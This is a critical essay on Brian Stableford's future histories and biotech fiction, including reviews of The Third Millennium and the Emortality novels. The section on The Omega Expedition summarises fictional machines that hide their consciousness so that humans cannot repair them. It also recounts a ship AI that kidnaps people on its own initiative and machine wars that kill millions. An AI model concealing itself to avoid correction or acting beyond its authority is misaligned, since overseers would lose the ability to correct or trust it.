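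The blogger is wrong, however, that the book hardly mentions climate change. Langford describes a runaway greenhouse effect and melting icecaps near the start of the millennium, Kirkus Reviews mentions a picture of London half under water, and the Los Angeles Times lists a rise in sea level among the early disasters. The blogger seems to have been thinking of energy policy. In his account, oil becomes too costly to extract and people put up with austerity until fusion arrives, with little help from renewable sources. A complaint about the neglect of renewables is more plausible, and Langford mentions that the *Guardian* had already objected to a perceived slight on solar power.

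### Technofreaks or utopians

American reviewers disagreed about *The Third Millennium*. The *Kirkus Reviews* critic called it one of the year's most peculiar books and thoroughly enjoyed it, praising its inventiveness, its "boggling" pictures and its upbeat view of humanity. Constance L. Foster, in *Library Journal*, recommended it for public and academic libraries. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer found it "monumentally tedious" and full of "technofreak delusions".

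The hostile reviewer's main charge was that scientists like Stableford and Langford cannot grasp that people outside the laboratory act from moral, religious, economic and political motives. The reviewer blamed their training, noting that Stableford had studied biology and that Langford was a military physicist. But Stableford was by then a professional sociologist, so this explanation is wrong, although the book could still be naive.

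In the book, farmers in the 2280s depend on artificial photosynthesis, but they do not notice until the 2290s that the new systems suffer in bad weather and that starlings are pecking holes in them. The reviewer remarked that peasants would have noticed within minutes, but that corporate monoculture had by then eliminated a billion of them. He or she was sure that the authors had missed the irony, which is hard to believe when the same history includes a suicidal robot and a chop made of grass. Whether or not the authors were joking, the book leaves out most of the politics by treating the loss of a billion peasants as a technical decision.

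The reviewer also complained that only chronology connected the details. The packager must share the blame for this, because an editor who replaces explanations with jokes is likely to end up with a list of inventions. The reviewer could not have known about the editing. But the editing does not answer the reviewer's objection to bioengineering itself, that human interventions in nature have usually left it poorer and less stable. Stableford's second step depends on genetic engineers doing much better than that.

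Even so, the Los Angeles Times credited the book with one real virtue, a sense of thinking on "a time scale appropriate to human survival". This was close to what Stableford had wanted readers to take from it.

The interviewers on the publicity tour upset Stableford much more. Every one of them, he wrote, seemed unable to grasp that he and Langford meant the society of 3000 to be a good one, "far better in every respect than ours". They were baffled that anyone could advocate artificial photosynthesis, let alone ectogenesis (growing babies outside the womb). Many resisted the idea that longer life was desirable. The Kirkus reviewer had no such difficulty, so the book cannot have been as unclear as the interviews suggested.

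### The public case for biotechnology

Ansible records that Stableford went to a futurological conference in Tokyo in May 1987. He apparently gave a lecture there that became *Mankind in the Third Millennium*, an essay published in the journal *Social Biology and Human Affairs* in 1989. Author Wars also lists the essay in his story collection *Sexual Chemistry*. He was now making the case for biotechnology in his own name, without a packager to rewrite it. In 2000 he contributed *Biotechnology and Utopia* to a journal of social and political philosophy.

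Stableford took his explanation of the public's hostility to biological inventions from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane wrote that people greet every physical invention as a blasphemy and every biological one as a perversion, but that once they are used to a biological invention, it tends to become a ritual they never question. He illustrated this with a short mock-history of the twentieth century, in which artificial algae produce a glut of food in the 1940s and the first child from an artificial womb is born in 1951, to the horror of the Pope. Stableford had long admired the essay, and *The Third Millennium* does something similar on a far larger scale.

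Stableford then added cooking and clothing to Haldane's list of early biological inventions, and concluded that nearly everything people call human nature is a product of biotechnology. He thought it followed that people who recoil from new biotechnology are rejecting the sort of thing that made them human. But a definition that includes cooking is too broad to support this argument, because someone can be glad of bread and still have doubts about artificial wombs.

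Stableford also argued that other writers should accept a duty of optimism and portray societies that use biotechnology boldly and benefit from it. In 1930 the philosopher C. E. M. Joad had declared it a duty to be as pessimistic as possible about the future, in the hope of annoying readers into proving him wrong. Stableford allowed that stories of nuclear devastation might have played some small part in preventing a nuclear war. But he argued that seventy-five years of gloomy fiction about biotechnology had failed to provoke people into proving it wrong and had made them more hostile to the technology.

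This is a stronger claim about the power of fiction than he had made in his thesis, where he argued that writers mostly amplified worries the public already had. If the thesis was right, hostile stories could have intensified the fear of biotechnology without being its main cause, and cheerful ones might not do much to remove it. British publishers kept turning down his own attempts at novels of this kind.

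In the same essay he blamed the opposition on "blind, unreasoning terror". That may describe some of the interviewers he met in 1985, but not the Los Angeles Times reviewer, who gave reasons. It also overlooks the dangers predicted in *The Third Millennium* itself. Langford said he and Stableford had thought a genetically engineered plague so likely that they included three.

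## Fiction about biotechnology, long life and intelligent machines

In 1991 Stableford described himself to Björklind as "somewhat of a propagandist for bio-technology". The description fits most of the science fiction he wrote after 1986. In the 1970s he had mainly used biology to make other planets interesting.

### Space adventures with difficult ecologies

The six Hooded Swan novels (1972–1975) are about Grainger, a sardonic pilot who flies a faster-than-light ship for other people. While marooned on a remote world, he picked up a benign mind parasite that sometimes takes over his body and drives it to feats of endurance. He keeps running into biological mysteries as he travels from planet to planet. He narrates like one of Raymond Chandler's detectives, a style Stableford thought nobody could resist after reading half a dozen of Chandler's books. In the six Daedalus Mission novels (1976–1979),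 a ship's crew sets out to find Earth's lost colonies.

Clute and Pringle, in SF Encyclopedia, call the ecologies of Stableford's early novels outrageous but plausible. They also say that the biology was sometimes too intricate for the adventure plots, and that Stableford seemed impatient with those plots. He had reason to be impatient, because a hero who must fly off to the next planet can solve a biological puzzle but can't stay to see how the solution changes a society.

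### Giving vampires a biochemistry

*The Empire of Fear* (1988) gave Stableford far more room for consequences. He said at ConFuse that he could not get rid of his "science fictional conscience", and that much fantasy and horror dissatisfied him because nobody had thought it through. If a monster was sitting under somebody's house, he wanted to know what it was made of and what it could and could not do. He treated vampires in the same way:

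1. He devised a biochemistry that would let vampires exist without magic.
2. He worked out what they would be like. They would live for an enormously long time, drink blood, and be both powerful and very attractive.
3. He asked how they would live among human beings. He found the lone vampire on the run from vengeful hunters hard to swallow, because creatures with these advantages would rule the world.
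4. He rewrote European history to match, from the Middle Ages to the present.

The third step is the most doubtful. Strength and long life are useful to rulers, but a small ruling class also needs many people to obey it. Stableford seems to explain this obedience partly by ignorance. In "The Man Who Loved the Vampire Lady", the 1986 story he expanded into the novel, vampires rule until the scientific method leads to a new understanding of what they are, so the biochemistry that makes them possible also threatens them.

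Stableford explored similar questions through werewolves and godlike beings in a trilogy that began with *The Werewolves of London* (1990). Clute and Pringle, who had found much of his earlier fiction emotionally remote, thought that with these books he suddenly became a novelist worthy of his own intelligence.

### From cut arguments to six novels

The explanations missing from *The Third Millennium* began to reappear as fiction in 1986, when the magazine *Interzone* published "...And He Not Busy Being Born", the mock-biography of a man who sleeps his way into the future. Stableford borrowed the form from utopias such as Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* and used the middle of the story to summarise his thousand-year history. He liked the result and wrote several more mock-biographies, mostly about the troubles of genetic engineers. One of them, the first version of "Mortimer Gray's History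 of Death", was too unconventional to sell. It interwove the long youth of a man who does not age with a history of humankind from the Neolithic to the year 3000.

A thriller would have been easier to sell, but Stableford distrusted the form. He explained why in a series of articles, and singled out one to Morgan, "How Should a Science Fiction Story End?" (*The New York Review of Science Fiction*, 1995). He objected to giving serious science fiction the "normalising and conventionally improving endings" of other popular genres, which he thought both morally and logically fatuous. This mattered to a propagandist for biotechnology because a thriller usually ends when somebody removes the danger and ordinary life resumes. If the danger comes from a new technology, the plot makes the technology look like a mistake, whatever the author thinks of it.

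Stableford decided that he could use conventional plots only if he made them obvious caricatures. *Architects of Emortality*, which he began late in 1986 under the title *Les Fleurs du Mal*, is a detective story set in a future where genetic engineering is an art form as well as an industry. The murder weapons are specially designed flowers, and a flower designer named Oscar Wilde helps two police officers, Charlotte Holmes and Hal Watson, investigate. Stableford admired the original Wilde's essay "The Decay of Lying" and hoped that a more relaxed society would recover the Decadent writers' belief in art for art's sake.

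Stableford used the same irony in his short stories about the nearer future, several of which Rich Horton reviewed in pieces collected in *Reviews of Brian Stableford's work, in his memory* (2024). In two of these stories, the technology works and the comedy comes from the law and the market. In "Taking the Piss", companies pay poor people to produce useful proteins in their urine, and an aimless young man becomes a target for industrial spies when his contains something unexpected. In "A Chip off the Old Block", divorcing parents complicate a bidding war over their son's valuable gene.

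Stableford first sold the longer work as shortened novellas. *Asimov's* published "Les Fleurs du Mal" in 1994 and a new version of "Mortimer Gray's History of Death" in 1995, and *Analog* published "Inherit the Earth" the same year. "Les Fleurs du Mal" was nominated for a Hugo and "Mortimer Gray's History of Death" for a Nebula, the two best-known awards in American science fiction.

Encouraged, Stableford outlined six novels. Every British publisher of science fiction turned them down. David Hartwell, an editor at the American firm Tor, agreed to test the market by commissioning one book at a time. He began with *Inherit the Earth*, partly because it looked most like an ordinary thriller and partly because *Analog*'s readers already knew it. The novels therefore came out in a different order from the events they describe:

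| Novel | Published | Takes place in | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cassandra Complex* | 2001 | 2041 | A biologist has hidden a flawed method of making mice live longer |
| *Inherit the Earth* | 1998 | 2193 | A kidnapping in a world where people can expect to reach at least 150 |
| *Architects of Emortality* | 1999 | 2495 | Murders among the last people who will grow old |
| *The Fountains of Youth* | 2000 | 2520–3025 | The autobiography of Mortimer Gray, a historian of death |
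| *Dark Ararat* | 2002 | about 2817 | Colonists reach a planet with a strange form of natural longevity |
| *The Omega Expedition* | 2002 | 3263 | Sleepers from the past wake to a choice of ways to live indefinitely |

In his introduction to *The Omega Expedition* (2002), Stableford gave another reason for the comedy. The future he imagined was gradually improving, and utopian fiction is notoriously boring because a good society produces so little drama. He therefore planned three fairly earnest thrillers followed by three flamboyant comedies, hoping that jokes would replace the lost suspense.

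### What long life does to people

Morgan credited Stableford with inventing the word "emortality", but Stableford credited it to Alvin Silverstein, who wrote *Conquest of Death* (1979). The people in Stableford's novels take centuries to achieve emortality. In the 2190s they hope for an "escalator effect", in which each treatment keeps them alive until a better one arrives. But tiny machines can repair an adult body for only about three hundred years. Engineers finally succeed by altering a fertilised egg, which is too late for everyone already born. In *Architects of Emortality*, people near the end of a three-hundred-year life share the world with young people who may never age.

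Stableford told Morgan that pain control and self-repair would at first make long-lived people more reckless, and that some would become addicted to extreme sports. Most people on Earth would later settle for safe, sedentary lives. The adventurous would leave to colonise the solar system, and their departure would make those who remained still more set in their ways. This is a biologist's explanation, since it depends on selection as well as on people changing their minds. Characters in the novels also worry about "robotization", a loss of mental flexibility in the very old, though nobody is sure that it happens.

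Living in safety also makes people curious about death. Gray takes up the subject after nearly dying in 2542, when a rift in the seabed boils the Coral Sea. He spends four hundred years writing a ten-volume history of death's former role in human affairs. While writing it, he has trouble with the Thanaticists, a briefly fashionable cult devoted to the aesthetics of death and disease.

Disease and longevity change families. Plagues have made all women sterile, so technicians grow children from stored eggs in artificial wombs. Almost everyone accepts that people who expect to live so long should have children of their own only after they die, so groups of foster parents raise the children. These households are not especially harmonious. Damon Hart, the hero of *Inherit the Earth*, has rebelled against his foster parents, and his friend Madoc Tamlin says he disappointed all six of his own.

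The novels give less support to the argument of *The Third Millennium* that long life makes people plan for the whole planet, because in them planetary management begins well before people live for centuries. A consortium of corporations takes over the Earth's resources after arranging a stock-market crash in 2025. Its members justify themselves with Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Hardin argued that farmers who share a pasture each gain by adding more animals, and together ruin it, unless an owner limits the grazing. The more cynical characters think the consortium is using his argument as an excuse for dictatorship.

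Planning sometimes fails. After the Coral Sea disaster, engineers work to protect the Earth against another eruption, but the supervolcano under Yellowstone erupts anyway, about a century before the events of *The Omega Expedition*. Some characters suspect sabotage.

By the time of the last novel there are several ways to live indefinitely:

- The inhabitants of Excelsior, a small artificial world, stop their physical development before puberty. Davida Berenike Columella, who wakes Tamlin, is 220 and looks about nine.
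- Many people in the outer solar system combine their bodies with machinery.
- Colonists on the planet of *Dark Ararat* have adapted its native biology, which may let them reshape their bodies for very different environments.
- Intelligent machines offer a fourth possibility, life as a robot.

Stableford does not choose between the rival forms. Their representatives put their cases to Adam Zimmerman, a financier who had himself frozen in 2035 because he was terrified of dying, but Zimmerman puts off the decision and returns to Manhattan. Tamlin tells Davida that living in the twenty-second century taught him to be wary of Heaven, and privately thinks that she and her sisters will never grow up.

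### Why the machines hide

*The Omega Expedition* is set in the 33rd century. Davida tells Tamlin that he has woken on 21 March 3263, after more than a thousand years in suspended animation. Kirkus Reviews gives the correct century, but Publishers Weekly and the publisher's own description, from Tor Publishing Group, place the story in the 35th, and Horton wrote of 31st-century emortals.

People in the novel divide artificial intelligences into "sloths", which are fairly stupid, and "silvers", which are cleverer. They do not know that some machines have become conscious and been hiding for centuries. Tamlin, lying awake as a prisoner, works out why the machines hide. If a conscious machine refused an order, its users would think it had broken down and repair it, so it would be sensible for the machine to keep doing its job perfectly and look discreetly for others of its kind. He wonders whether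 humans could ever accept that a machine might have its own opinion about what "working properly" means.

The ultrasmart machines are also afraid of one another. Repair could reduce one to a sloth, and a more powerful machine could absorb it. Secrecy has made them paranoid, and they cannot agree on when or how to reveal themselves. The crisis begins when a machine called Eido arrives in the solar system from the planet of *Dark Ararat*, where humans and conscious machines already deal openly with each other. Acting on its own initiative, a spaceship called *Child of Fortune* then kidnaps Tamlin, Zimmerman, Gray and several others from Excelsior and puts them aboard Eido's ship, hoping that hostile machines will not fire on such valuable passengers.

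The machines want Gray because of a conversation he had centuries earlier. He had fallen through the Arctic ice in a snowmobile, and while he waited for rescue he talked with its navigation system about death. He didn't know that his friend Emily Marchant was broadcasting the exchange. Humans enjoyed the drama, but the machines remembered that a frightened man had treated a fairly simple machine as a companion in misfortune. They came to regard him as the human most likely to negotiate a fair compromise. The snowmobile's mind has since grown into la Reine des Neiges, the Snow Queen, one of the most powerful machines in the story. Gray complains that she could have kept in touch, and that the machines should have approached him openly.

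The machines also want Tamlin for a less friendly reason, to find out what weapons humans may still have. Before his friends froze him, somebody had infected him with an experimental weapon that can turn a person into a puppet. Christine Caine, another of the sleepers, has a reputation as a mass murderer because somebody tested an earlier version on her.

Stableford's machines have feelings, and Tamlin argues that they need some equivalent of emotion to become independent. A mind that only calculates needs somebody else to set its goals, so an independent machine must want something for itself. Tamlin suspects that machines became conscious through play, since people first used smart machinery widely in games and virtual entertainments. Science-fiction writers had more often supposed that consciousness would arrive with enough computing power. Tamlin admits that he thought of his theory while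 full of painkillers, but the machines' behaviour supports it. They love stories, and they stage elaborate dramas for their prisoners when they could simply talk to them.

### How the war ends

Kirkus Reviews describes a threatened war among posthuman factions and machines. When the war comes, the machines fight one another. Some try to absorb or enslave their rivals, but they mostly fight over ships, factories and fusion reactors that are not yet conscious, because a machine that controls these can decide how to grow and reproduce. This endangers humans, who depend on the same equipment for air and heat.

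La Reine rescues the prisoners from Eido's ship and hides them in a hollowed-out asteroid, where hostile software destroys her. Before she dies, she tries to persuade Zimmerman to live as a robot. Her faction could have forced people to change but prefers to persuade them. The survivors wait in the dark, with bad plumbing, until Marchant arrives to fetch Gray.

The fighting is fiercest on Ganymede, but no humans die there. Fewer than a hundred die on Titan, and fewer than ten thousand in the whole solar system outside Earth and its surroundings. Tens of thousands die on the Moon and millions on Earth. Tamlin attributes the difference to the machines' habits. Machines in the outer system had always kept people alive in places where a failure would kill them, and had come to see themselves as guardians. Earth's machines had no such tradition, and some used people as weapons. More people would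 have died if machines from the outer system had not moved to Earth after the Yellowstone eruption. In the end the machines make treaties, keep competing but without violence, and protect the humans who now depend on their goodwill.

This is a good sociological explanation, because the machines' work has shaped their character. But centuries of service might equally have produced resentment, and Tamlin says that things turned out well "for one reason or another, or possibly none at all". He also describes the more likely outcome, in which the machines neglect the habitats, the survivors give up flesh to become machines themselves, and Earth becomes a reservation for obsolete creatures. The actual ending does follow Stableford's rule for endings, since nobody destroys the machines or puts humans back in charge.

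### Ideas, lectures and flat characters

Horton called the series one of the most ambitious and coherent future histories of recent years. He found the talk in the last volume interesting, though there was arguably too much of it. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found the characters sometimes flat but the possibilities of posthuman life compelling. The *Kirkus* reviewer complained of an "exposition-clogged approach" that often slowed the story to a crawl.

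Stableford opened *The Omega Expedition* with a long summary of the other five novels and apologised for the "torrent of data". After what had happened to his explanations in 1985, he understandably wanted to keep them all. But Simon, a book blogger who counted the series among his favourites, thought this volume the weakest and pointed out that earlier ones had conveyed just as much without lecturing. He also noticed that *Dark Ararat* had already used the device of a newly woken sleeper who needs everything explained.

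The treatment of the war supports the complaint. Tamlin covers it in one short chapter, mostly reflection and casualty figures, and says that the digressions matter more than the mechanics in a story of this kind. Stableford was entitled to avoid a conventional climax, but after hundreds of pages of discussion about a coming war, a reader may reasonably want to see some of it.

Horton thought that Stableford wrote about human relationships, especially romantic ones, too distantly. Stableford writes with less distance about the machines in *The Omega Expedition*. After the war has begun, Tamlin finds a copy of *Child of Fortune*'s mind dying in a badly made android body. It admits that the kidnapping set off the fighting and says that it had not known how hard it is to make a living thing. Tamlin is angry with it at first, but then he carries the body back through the tunnels for a proper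 funeral, because he was the only person it had ever really talked to.
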